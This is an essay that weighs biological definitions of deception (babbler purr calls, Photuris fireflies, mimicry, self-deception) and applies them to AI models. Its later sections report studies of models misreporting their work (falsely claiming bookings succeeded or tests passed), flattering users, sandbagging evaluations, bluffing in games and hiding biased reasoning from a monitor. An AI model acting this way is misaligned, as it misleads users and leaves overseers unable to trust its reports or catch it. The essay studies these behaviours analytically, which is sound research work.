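Birch also offers a real candidate, the southern pied babbler, a bird that lives in family groups in the dry savannah of southern Africa. Adults give a "purr call" when they bring food to nestlings, and by 14 days old the nestlings have learned to associate the call with food. They are more likely to beg when they hear it if they haven't eaten recently. When researchers played recordings of the call each time an adult brought food, the nestlings learned the association faster.

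Once the young have left the nest, adults also give the call when they have no food, in the minutes after an alarm call. The fledglings move towards the adult, away from the nest and from where the predator was. Birch describes this as something like a white lie, in which the adult promises food to get the young out of danger.

His definition requires neither a false belief nor any particular pattern of benefit and harm. In his view, a signal sent in one situation is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

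- It makes the receiver behave in a certain way.
- The receiver responds this way because the behaviour is beneficial in a different situation, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it is beneficial in the actual one.
- The signal is part of the sender's strategy.
- Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the effects of the receiver's response in the actual situation.

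The fledgling comes because the call used to signal food. Any protection from the predator doesn't explain why it responds, but does help explain why adults call, so Birch considers the call both deceptive and cooperative. The call is altruistic only if the caller isn't the fledgling's parent and calling reduces the caller's own lifetime reproduction, which it might do by attracting the predator. Nobody knows whether calling reduces the caller's reproduction.

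The weak point is the claim that protection doesn't explain the fledgling's response. Each fledgling learns to come for food, but its readiness to learn this may have evolved partly because young birds that came when called were less likely to be eaten. The researchers who studied the calls suggest that adults purr at the nest to teach an association that will be useful after fledging. If escaping predators helped shape this learning, the response exists partly for that purpose, and the call isn't deceptive on Birch's definition. Comparing populations with many and few predators would help. If nestlings learn the association more readily where there are more predators, that would count against Birch's description.

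Even if the example holds, Birch expects few others. The adult must have a history of dealing with the situation and the receiver must not, or the receiver would have evolved or learned its own response. The two must also share enough interests for the adult's behaviour to evolve as help. Birch finds it hard to imagine both conditions being met except between adults and young.

### What counts as a misinformative state

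Birch mainly objects that Artiga and Paternotte's earlier definition leaves "misinformative state" undefined. If the term means a false belief, the definition may exclude insects. If it means any internal state that makes some false possibility more probable, the definition covers far too much.

Suppose a species has one alarm call for both hawks and eagles, and diving for cover is the best response to either. Each is overhead 1% of the time, and the call raises the probability of each to 50%. When the danger is a hawk, the call has also raised the probability of an eagle, although none is there, so the listener's state is misinformative by Skyrms's test. If selection kept the call because of the state it produces, the call has the function of misinforming, and every honest alarm is deceptive, even though the caller is giving the best warning it can.

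Birch's definition excludes this call because diving for cover is beneficial in both situations, and both explain why the response exists. It includes the *Photuris* flash because the male's response exists only because it helps males find mates.

### Deception as a kind of mimicry

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte revise their definition to meet this objection. A trait mimics a model's trait if its function is to cause in the receiver the same representation that the model's trait would cause, by being a partial copy of the model. The mimicry is deceptive if the trait's function is to cause that representation with false content. For example, the function of a stick insect's shape and colour is to make a bird represent a branch where there is none.

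Under the revised definition, a trait can be deceptive even when it fails to deceive. For example, a hoverfly's bands can be deceptive even if every bird that sees them on a given day recognises the fly.

A definition based on selected function doesn't require the model to be present, or even to exist. One moth's caterpillar looks like a snake but not like any particular species, and some Australian orchids resemble a whole group of yellow and brown pea flowers. The definition also covers the scarlet kingsnakes of the Sandhills, which kept their rings after the local coral snakes disappeared. The rings no longer predict danger but still influence predators. *Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) argues that theories of communication based on predictive information and theories based on influence describe deceptive signals differently in some unstable systems. A definition based on selected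 function counts the rings as deceptive as long as misleading predators explains why the snakes have them.

Artiga and Paternotte treat a human lie as a partial copy of the true statement that an honest speaker would make in the same words, even if nobody has ever said that sentence. Every lie therefore meets the copying requirement. The requirement excludes more cases among animals, where a plain light or a disruptive pattern may copy nothing.

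They reply to Birch and to Fallis and Lewis, who raised a similar worry, that a misinformative state is a representation with false content. The sight of a monarch may raise the probability that a viceroy is present, but it doesn't make a bird represent anything false. Likewise, an alarm call that doesn't distinguish hawks from eagles omits information without producing a falsehood.

The reply works only with a suitable account of what receivers represent. The alarm call has to mean "hawk or eagle" to be true, but if the flash meant "mate or predator", it would be true as well. Skyrms and Barrett's proposal gives the right meaning for both signals. Caller and listener both benefit from diving for cover whether the predator is a hawk or an eagle, but the two fireflies both benefit only if the female is a mate. The proposal doesn't cover the stick insect, because a twig has no interests to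 share with a bird. Artiga and Paternotte could use a theory on which a bird represents a twig if it has a mechanism whose function is to produce a certain internal state when a twig is there. But they don't commit to any theory of representation, so their definition can't settle cases where those theories disagree.

Artiga and Paternotte also use representation to criticise definitions based on games. Game models contain signals, actions and payoffs, but usually not what the players represent, so theorists try to define deception without it. Artiga and Paternotte's counterexample is a double bluff, in which a speaker truthfully tells a distrustful listener that a road is dangerous, expecting the listener to conclude that it is safe. The statement deceives even though it is true. Their own definition can cover this case if the double bluffer is copying a liar. A liar who called a safe road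 dangerous would lead the same listener to conclude, correctly, that it was safe.

The revised definition has more trouble with very simple receivers. Bacteria communicate, and it seems possible for one to exploit another's response to a chemical. But if bacteria represent nothing, they can't be deceived under this definition. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria may have some minimal form of cognition, and that if they don't, such cases only look like deception because they share its usual features, such as a benefit to the sender and a cost to the receiver.

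The definition also has to include the male moth that flies towards a bolas spider, but the moth may do little more than follow a scent upwind. A theory that attributes a representation to any mechanism with the function of responding to a female's scent would include the moth, but probably many bacteria too. A more demanding theory might exclude both. The second reply is also awkward for philosophers who argued in their earlier paper that a definition should, other things being equal, cover what scientists call deception. Birch's definition avoids this problem because it depends on why a receiver responds, not on what it represents.

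### People who mislead without knowing it

Artiga and Paternotte's account covers human lies because intentions can provide functions. Krstić goes further, arguing that people can deceive each other, and themselves, without intending to mislead. In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) distinguishes a behaviour's function from its result. When a western hognose snake faces a predator, it may turn over and play dead. The function of this behaviour is to mislead the predator, and the result is that the predator leaves. If the snake misleads an animal that would never have eaten it, the snake has still deceived that animal, though it gains nothing.

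A person may similarly want a result without knowing that it depends on misleading anyone. Some women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the plant belladonna to widen their pupils, which people considered beautiful. Modern studies have found that people's pupils widen most when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating. Krstić concludes that the women looked more attractive because they seemed, falsely, to be attracted to whoever was looking at them. The women did not know this and only wanted to be beautiful, but he argues that the practice's function was still to mislead.

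These women resemble the carver who copies a bent wooden minnow without knowing why fish prefer it. Whether they misled their admirers depends on what the admirers took wide pupils to mean. If wide pupils were attractive because they seemed to show interest, the practice spread by misleading people. But admirers may simply have liked large, dark eyes, as a fish may approach any small light, and then there may have been no error. The pupil studies make Krstić's explanation plausible, but they can't show that Venetian women copied each other for that reason.

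Krstić applies the same idea to self-deception, which is hard to explain as something people do intentionally. A man who set out to convince himself that he was good at his job would have to believe that he was bad at it and hide his plan from himself. Another approach, which Krstić associates with the philosopher Alfred Mele, treats self-deception as biased reasoning. In Mele's example, Sid wants Roz to love him, so he interprets her refusals to date him as playing hard to get. Krstić objects that Sid has made a mistake rather than deceived himself.

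On Krstić's account, people deceive themselves if a desire, emotion or interest leads them to do something whose function in that context is to mislead, and it misleads them because it has that function. For example, a man who is bad at his job might blame his boss whenever he fails. This relieves his anxiety, and he may notice the relief without realising that he gets it by misleading himself. No paradox arises, because he has no plan to deceive himself that he would have to hide from himself.

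It is hard to show that blaming the boss has this function, because a true excuse would also relieve his anxiety. The habit might persist because of the occasions when the boss was at fault. Krstić allows the same behaviour to have different functions in different contexts, but each function needs its own history of selection or learning. Likewise, Sid meets Krstić's conditions if people interpret evidence in this biased way because earlier false interpretations comforted them, so the disagreement with Mele is about the history of the bias.

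### Benefit now and selection in the past

Biologists who study deception in the field usually look for a false signal that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte accept this as a practical guide, since a trait normally acquires a function by benefiting its bearer. But a trait's present benefit is only indirect evidence of why selection kept it. When a trapped male firefly attracts others into a web, the spider gets more food whether its bite evolved to alter his flashing or merely injures him.

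Stronger evidence comes from details that are hard to explain unless they mislead, such as the eye spots on the Philippine frogfish's bait or the blend of compounds on the early spider orchid's lip. A deep-sea anglerfish's plain glowing bait has no such details.

As with the moth on bark, it is hard to tell whether selection favoured a stick insect's shape because it misled birds or because it hid the insect from them. The experiments with twig-like caterpillars show that misidentification can protect an insect, but they do not show how often it did so in the past.

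A pair of equally foul-tasting butterflies, the viceroy and the monarch, poses a different problem for the definition based on benefit. Searcy and Nowicki require that the response would be appropriate if the signal meant something that is in fact false. Birch objects that this is too permissive, since fleeing from an alarm call would also be appropriate if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming. Similarly, avoiding a viceroy would be appropriate if its pattern meant "monarch", which is false, and the viceroy benefits. The definition would therefore count the viceroy as deceptive unless the pattern means "foul-tasting".

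The table applies three definitions to these cases. The benefit column uses Searcy and Nowicki's conditions, and the last column uses Artiga and Paternotte's revised definition.

| Case | Intention | Benefit | Selected function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoverfly | No | Yes, if the bird leaves it alone | Yes, if selection kept the bands because they misled birds |
| *Photuris* female | No, as far as anyone can tell | Yes, if she gets a meal | Yes |
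| Anglerfish | No | Yes for frogfish, probably for deep-sea species | Yes for the fish-shaped bait, uncertain for a plain glowing one |
| Orchid | No | Yes, if its scent counts as a signal and the bee spreads pollen | Yes |
| Two equally foul-tasting butterflies | No | No, if the pattern means "foul-tasting" | No |
| Stick insect | No | Only if its shape counts as a signal | Yes, if selection kept its shape because birds took it for a twig |

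## Definitions of AI deception taken from animal signalling

A *Photuris* female can lure a male whether or not she has any idea what he believes. Similarly, AI models that generate text, such as those behind chatbots, sometimes give misleading answers, but there is no agreement about whether these models have beliefs or intentions. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and further training then rewards some of their outputs over others.

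In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann reviews the dispute over whether AI models have beliefs and desires. Some philosophers argue that beliefs and desires best explain what AI models write, just as they best explain what people do. Others think AI models repeat patterns from their training text, or play a character, in which case any beliefs belong to the character.

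In the 1970s, researchers taught signs to apes and reported that the animals were using language. Herbert Terrace later reviewed videos of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see a similar reliance on anecdote in claims that AI systems scheme, and they advise researchers to avoid unwarranted mental terms. Biologists already defined deception without such terms, so AI researchers borrowed their definitions.

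### Whose belief counts

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, define deception by its effects and cite research on animal signals as their starting point. A sender, which they call the signaler, emits a signal. The receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, which may be indirect or come much later.
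- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
- The receiver's belief conflicts with the sender's belief.

The first two conditions are close to Searcy and Nowicki's definition for animals. The third differs because Searcy and Nowicki compare what a signal means with the state of the world, while Chen and colleagues compare the receiver's belief with the sender's. They say that the receiver's belief may be true.

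An orchid has no beliefs for the male bee's belief to conflict with, so the definition, read literally, excludes one of the clearest cases of deception without intent. It also brings back the problem it was supposed to avoid, because applying the third condition to an AI model requires deciding what the model believes.

The third condition does correctly exclude honest mistakes. Suppose an AI model tells a driver that a bridge is open, and the driver rates the answer highly. If the AI model's information is out of date and the bridge has closed, the answer is an honest mistake, like the capuchin's alarm at the peccary. The driver and the AI model agree, so the third condition isn't met. If Chen and colleagues compared the driver's belief with the truth instead, the mistake would count as deception.

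Now suppose the AI model has information that the bridge is closed and tells the driver that it is open, but the bridge has just reopened. The driver ends up with a true belief, but the answer is still deceptive on this definition. On the traditional definition, it would be a failed attempt to deceive. Chen and colleagues use another standard for longer exchanges, in which "sustained deception" requires the receiver's beliefs to keep departing from the truth. A long series of such answers would therefore not be sustained deception, even though every signal in it was deceptive.

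Chen and colleagues also define receivers broadly enough to include reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system during training. In their example, an AI system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points by circling to hit targets instead of finishing the race. The formula seems to have worked correctly, since it counted the targets accurately. The people who chose it had expected a high score to mean a good race, so if anyone made a receiver error, it was a person who read the score that way.

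### When a made-up answer counts as deception

An AI model hallucinates when it produces nonsense or makes things up, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues exclude hallucination from deception on the grounds that it involves no direct interaction between sender and receiver and brings the sender no explicit gain. These are poor reasons for excluding a chatbot's invented reference, because the chatbot gives it to a user, who may believe it and rate the answer highly.

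Chen and colleagues discuss this case and call it an "incidentally beneficial" error. They treat a falsehood as deception only if the AI model produces it more often when it brings a larger gain, it recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time, and experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do. They use the same reasoning to separate deception from "bullshit", a term some philosophers apply to AI outputs produced with indifference to the truth.

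These tests are a better basis for the distinction, but they can still classify a coincidence as a strategy. An AI model might invent more references on obscure subjects because it knows less about them. Users who ask about those subjects might also be worse at spotting an invented reference, and so give higher ratings. The falsehoods would then recur reliably, influence users and be more common where they earned higher ratings, even if the ratings had not caused them.

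The requirement that the pattern strengthen over time helps show whether rewards cause the behaviour, but an experiment would test this more directly. Researchers could train two copies of an AI model, one with raters who check every reference and one with raters who don't. If the second copy invents more references, the difference in rewards explains the extra ones.

The tests can also conflict with the formal definition. Thormann suggests that training an AI model to please its users might give it the systematically false belief that all their ideas are brilliant. Its praise could pass all three tests but would fail the definition's third condition, because the model would share the user's belief.

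### Games in which a false message pays

Samuel Taylor and Benjamin Bergen (2025) used a functional account of deception to test whether AI models deceive when nobody has told them to. They used two-player games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has two possible moves and the payoffs depend on both players' moves. They added a phase in which the AI model could send the other player any message, and varied how useful a false message would be.

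Two invented games show why the variation matters. In both, the AI model announces "left" or "right" and then makes its move, and the other player believes the announcement. In the first game, both players win a point if their moves match. In the second, the other player wins a point if the moves match, and the AI model wins a point if they don't.

| AI model's announcement | Its points in the first game | Its points in the second game |
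|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 1 |

An AI model that misstates its move only because it lost track of its plan should do so about equally often in both games. If it does so more often in the second, its false messages depend on the payoffs.

Taylor and Bergen found that every AI model they tested misrepresented its move in at least some conditions. The models were generally more likely to do so when it would benefit them, and those better at reasoning tended to deceive more often.

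This is good evidence against random error, and it doesn't depend on deciding whether the AI models had intentions. It is weaker evidence that they benefited in the biologist's sense. A firefly that catches a male gets a meal, while points in a game are worth something to an AI model only if it treats them as worth having. The models may also have learned from human writing that players bluff in competitive games, and followed that pattern without working out what the other player would believe.

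### Stick insects, opossums and poker players

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, care a great deal about that last difference. They want to detect when an AI system is deceiving strategically, and testing a detection method requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. To sort the examples, they adapt the levels of deception that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson introduced for animals in 1986.

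| Level | What produces the deception | Example outside AI | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The deceiver's form, which it can't switch off | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator trained to make pictures that another AI system can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned | An innate or learned response to a trigger | An opossum plays dead when threatened | An AI model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice |
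| Tactical | An expectation about what another party will think | A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold | An AI system that underperforms on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

Mitchell's framework separates innate responses from learned ones. Smith and colleagues merge the two because they see no obvious counterpart to the distinction in the training of an AI model. The orchid is a passive deceiver under their scheme, and a *Photuris* female is probably a conditioned one, since a simple rule could explain her answers.

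Smith and colleagues study only tactical deception. Their definition draws on one from Apollo Research and requires a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They accept that the lower levels of deception can do harm. For example, sycophancy, an AI model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, may feed the delusions of vulnerable people. But developers can measure sycophancy in a model's outputs and change the model's training to reduce it. An AI system that knew about the measurements and was deceiving strategically could try to defeat them, and researchers would then need another way to catch it.

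This is a sensible way to choose a research problem, but it depends on whether researchers can tell the levels apart. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests a conditioned response.

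One of their AI examples is harder to interpret. Researchers trained an AI model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor missed. The model could have been planning to hide information from the monitor, or it could just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow. They would test this by changing the model's circumstances, especially what it has reason to believe, and seeing whether the summaries change.

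An applicant who loses a loan is no better off if the cause was a habit. A definition based on selected function would also treat the two explanations alike if training kept the harsh wording because it got past the monitor.

### Definitions that keep belief and intention

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) kept the mental terms belief and intention but defined them by how an agent would act in different circumstances. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen differently had the effect already been in place. One agent deceives another if it intends to cause the other's decision, the other believes a false claim, and the deceiver does not believe that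 claim.

The paper's main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Its commander gets 2 points if the army isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army, but can't see whether the army is weak. Suppose the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. The commander of a weak army then gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating, so weak armies defend, as strong ones do. The enemy is right not to attack defenders, because nine in ten of them are strong.

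Ward and colleagues say that a weak army deceives the enemy by defending, because the enemy then acts as though it knew the army was strong. Fallis and Lewis would disagree. Weak and strong armies both defend, so seeing one defend leaves the enemy's estimate of the probability that it is strong unchanged at 0.9. Ward and colleagues treat acting on a good bet as holding a belief, so they can count a bluff as deception even when the enemy has fully allowed for it.

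Their definition rightly doesn't count errors as deception. A tennis umpire who misjudges where a ball landed and wrongly calls it in deceives nobody, because the umpire believes the call. A submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield doesn't deceive another submarine if noise garbles the message, because it didn't intend the resulting mistake. The orchid fails the intention condition, since it makes no decision that would have been different if the bee were already there. They acknowledge that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends.

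Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, still requires a deceiver to have goals but makes that requirement easy to meet. On this account, an AI system can deceive if it can cause false beliefs in others and does so because those beliefs serve its goals. As Thormann explains, Dung counts a system as having goals whenever attributing them helps people explain or predict what it does. Systems that meet this minimum then differ along five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. The account can therefore cover both clumsy and sophisticated deceivers and still describe how they differ.

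Thormann thinks Dung's minimum condition is so low that ordinary mistakes can meet it. Suppose an AI model's training text included forum posts falsely claiming that there is a seahorse emoji. The model represents the claim as true, repeats it to a user and links to a post as evidence, which convinces the user. If the model has the goal of getting good feedback, and convincing users with links serves that goal, it meets Dung's condition even though it has only passed on its own error. Thormann concedes that Dung never offered the condition as a definition of strategic deception, and that Dung gives beliefs priority in systems that have them.

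Thormann's alternative uses generalised beliefs and desires ("g-beliefs" and "g-desires"), which are internal states that work together to guide behaviour and exist because they do so. They must also combine flexibly. A thermostat has both in a very limited form, because it can pair any measured temperature with any target. On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to hold a false belief that it doesn't share, and does so because it g-desires that they hold this belief and g-believes that its behaviour will produce it. A thermostat can't do this, since it has no states about anyone else's beliefs.

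| Case | Chen and colleagues | Dung | Thormann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid scented like a female bee | No, as the orchid has no belief | Only if an orchid has goals | No |
| Opossum that always plays dead when threatened | Only if it believes it is alive | Yes | No |
| AI model that repeats its own error about the emoji | No | Yes, if this serves its goals | No |
| AI model that flatters users by habit | Yes, if it believes the flattery is false | Yes, if this serves its goals | No |
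| AI system that hides its abilities so that testers will underestimate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Thormann's definition gives the clearest answers in the table, but only because the descriptions include what is going on inside each system. With a real AI model, researchers have to find that out. They can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and Thormann cites several studies in which such classifiers could distinguish true statements from false ones. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, models told to lie represented true statements in the way they otherwise represented false ones. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity from honest runs, the models answered honestly.

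Another study found that AI models also represent what a character in a story believes, but evidence is missing that they represent what their own listener believes. Thormann proposes looking for a representation, as a model finishes a deceptive answer, that the listener is about to acquire a false belief, and then disrupting that representation. If the model became worse at deceiving, the representation would probably have been helping to produce the deception.

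## Selection, receiver error and sender benefit in trained AI outputs

Researchers don't need to know what an AI model represents about its listeners to investigate whether training made it mislead people. They can compare the model before and after training, look up which answers earned high scores, and train a second copy under different conditions. Biologists can do little of this for hoverflies, partly because there is no record of which birds their ancestors fooled.

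### How training strengthens a tendency

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, an AI model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes answers that people compare or rate. Collecting these ratings is slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second system, called a reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the chatbot's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

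Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of an answer *y* before training, its probability afterwards is

*p*(*y*) × *w*(*y*)/*W*.

Here *w*(*y*) is a weight that rises exponentially with the answer's reward, and *W* is the average weight of the original model's answers. Biologists use the same formula to calculate the share of a population with a given trait after one generation, with fitness in place of *w* and average fitness in place of *W*.

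Suppose an AI model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. If agreeing has a weight of 3 and correcting has a weight of 1, the average weight is 1.4, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 0.2 × 3/1.4, or 43%. This process can't create a tendency that starts at zero, but it can quickly make a rare one common. With the same weights, a tendency that starts at one answer in 1,000 reaches 87% after eight steps.

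To find out how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a system write several answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the system agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the others.

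Natural selection and reinforcement learning both make successful traits or behaviors more common, but through different processes. Hoverflies in a population have slightly different bands, and the flies that birds spare leave more offspring. In reinforcement learning, one AI model produces different answers, and the training procedure uses their scores to adjust the model's single set of parameters, without any reproduction. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas the training procedure calculates which parameter changes should raise the score.

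A trained AI is therefore more like an animal that learns than a species that evolves. A dog that whines at the door has one brain, which changes when whining gets the door opened. If learning can give a behaviour a function, and trial and error by lure makers can give a fishing lure one, there is no obvious reason why training can't do the same for an AI's outputs.

Another difference is that a reward model usually stays the same while the chatbot changes. Brower's starlings stopped avoiding banded mealworms when most of them were harmless, but a fixed reward model gives a persuasive falsehood the same high score however often the chatbot produces it. Nothing then limits the falsehood's spread until the developer notices or collects new ratings.

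Pretraining is a weaker parallel to natural selection. It also keeps what works, but only in the sense of matching what a person wrote. An AI model learns to write "studies show" in certain places because people write it there, and whether the phrase convinces anyone has no effect on training. A pretrained model can therefore mislead readers even though no reader's mistake helped shape what it writes.

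People may have kept using a phrase because it persuaded others. If so, an AI model that copies the phrase is like a factory that copies an old decoy pattern to make garden ornaments. *AI Deception* likewise lists imitation of training data and badly specified rewards as separate sources of deception.

### Studies of misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two AI models that were small even for the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups saw work from before and after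 training without knowing which was which.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and once with one trained on the preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this method because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

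| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose substantially while correctness barely improved. The last two columns include only problems the AI model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were judging wrong work on the same problems. After training, the wrong answers were better argued and the faulty programs were harder to check. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes per question in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

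Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded only correct work. Correctness improved, and the evaluators' approval of wrong work rose much less. Since the runs differed mainly in what earned the reward, this is strong evidence that the flawed rewards made the errors more convincing. In the control, the question-answering model's arguments were generally unconvincing, because its reward depended only on which option it chose.

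The programming result is harder to interpret as selection for misleading people. No one read the programs during training, so the reward can't have depended on anyone believing they worked. The programs were rewarded for passing simple tests, and later misled students who relied on similar tests. Similarly, people mistake hoverflies for wasps, although selection by birds presumably shaped the flies' bands. For the questions, the reward models had learned from people's judgements, so human errors could influence the training indirectly.

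In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the reward depended more directly on the receiver's mistake. The researchers trained AI models on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by another AI model. In one task, an assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant started from a safety-trained model that had behaved well in this task, but within a few rounds of training it learned to say that bookings had succeeded or to talk users out of booking.

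This shows that training can strengthen a falsehood because receivers believe it, but not how often that happens with real customers, who may complain after discovering at the airport that they have no ticket. In a separate task, only 2% of the simulated users gave good feedback for harmful encouragement, and the AI model learned to give it to those users while treating the rest properly. A learned link between a cue and a response could be enough to explain this seemingly calculating behavior, as with a *Photuris* female's different answers to different males.

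In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measured whether training an AI model for user satisfaction weakens the connection between its claims and the information it has. They set up 3,600 scenarios in which a shopping assistant advised a user who wanted a product with a certain feature. In a third of the scenarios, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature. In another third, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest, the assistant had no information either way.

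| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it before training | Claimed the product had it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three kinds of scenario were equally common, these figures show how far a user could rely on a claim. Before training, the assistant's information supported 73% of its claims that the product had the feature. After training, it supported 39%. By Skyrms's measure, the information such a claim carried about whether the assistant had evidence for the feature fell from 1.13 bits to 0.23 bits, so a shopper who knew this would largely ignore the claim.

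Liang and colleagues also compared the AI model's claims with its beliefs, which they estimated by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the two. It is close to 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated, and close to 0 if the model consistently states either what it believes or the opposite. Training raised the index by 0.285, while the model's beliefs seemed to stay about as accurate. This suggests indifference to the truth rather than confusion or systematic lying, although a probability on a multiple-choice question is a limited measure of belief.

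The evaluators were more satisfied after training, and more than 80% of responses received the highest rating. But true statements that left a misleading impression became more common, and the harm they did to evaluators' purchasing decisions nearly doubled. An assistant can therefore cause receiver error without saying anything false, for example by praising a product's screen to a shopper and leaving out its poor battery.

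More recent work has examined coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run programs with little supervision. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated the work's success.

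These rates count bad claims, not receiver errors. Users had noticed the problem in the second collection, and the study doesn't measure how often they fail to notice. But checking is difficult even with full records. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. A version with detailed instructions based on known kinds of error found 87%. So a grader that sees everything a coding agent did could still reward many false reports.

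Training on human ratings also relies on raters being more consistent than they are. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people will accept a preference they never expressed, a high rating is weak evidence that the rater examined an answer and believed it.

### What could count as a benefit

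A *Photuris* female that lures a male gets a meal, which helps her survive and produce eggs. An AI model doesn't eat or have offspring, so a definition of deception that requires a benefit to the sender must count something else as the benefit.

Reward is the most obvious candidate for the sender's benefit, because a false report that a rater believes gets a higher score than an honest report of failure. But the training procedure uses the score only to adjust the model's parameters, so reward has no value beyond strengthening the behaviour that earned it. By contrast, a biologist can establish that a firefly has gained a meal without knowing whether luring has become more common as a result. If reward is the benefit, requiring a benefit adds almost nothing to requiring selection. There may also be no reward once the model is in use, in which case a false report to a customer would bring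 it no benefit.

The benefit could instead be that the tendency to make false reports is retained, much as a gene is said to benefit when it leaves more copies. But genes usually spread by helping the organisms that carry them, and biologists can measure that help separately, so they can ask whether an alarm call is selfish or altruistic. This question is hard to ask about a tendency in an AI model because there is no agreed way to say what would make the model itself better or worse off.

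Continued deployment is more like survival. Developers run many copies of a popular AI model and eventually withdraw models that few people use. But any one answer has a tiny effect on whether a model stays in use, and the model's price and speed may matter much more. False reports could also shorten a model's time in use. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a report after challenging it, and 40% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. Whether a false report helps the model stay in use therefore depends on how often users discover that it is false.

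The developer's revenue is a benefit measurable in money, and Williams and colleagues note that training for user satisfaction suits companies' commercial interests. But the developer isn't the sender. When the flashes of a male firefly trapped in a web attract other males, the spider gets more food but the firefly gains nothing. If the developer gains and the AI model doesn't, the model is more like a fishing lure than an angler. The developer may not want the false reports either, since it could lose customers over them.

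At most one of these candidates, continued deployment, is both a gain for the AI model and separate from the selection it is supposed to explain, and it depends only weakly on any particular answer. This is a good reason to prefer definitions based on selected function for AI outputs, since they don't require the sender to benefit.

### "All tests pass"

Suppose a coding assistant changes a program and reports "all tests pass", although it hasn't run any tests. The user believes the report and accepts the code. This is a receiver error whether or not the code works, because the user mistakes an untested program for a tested one.

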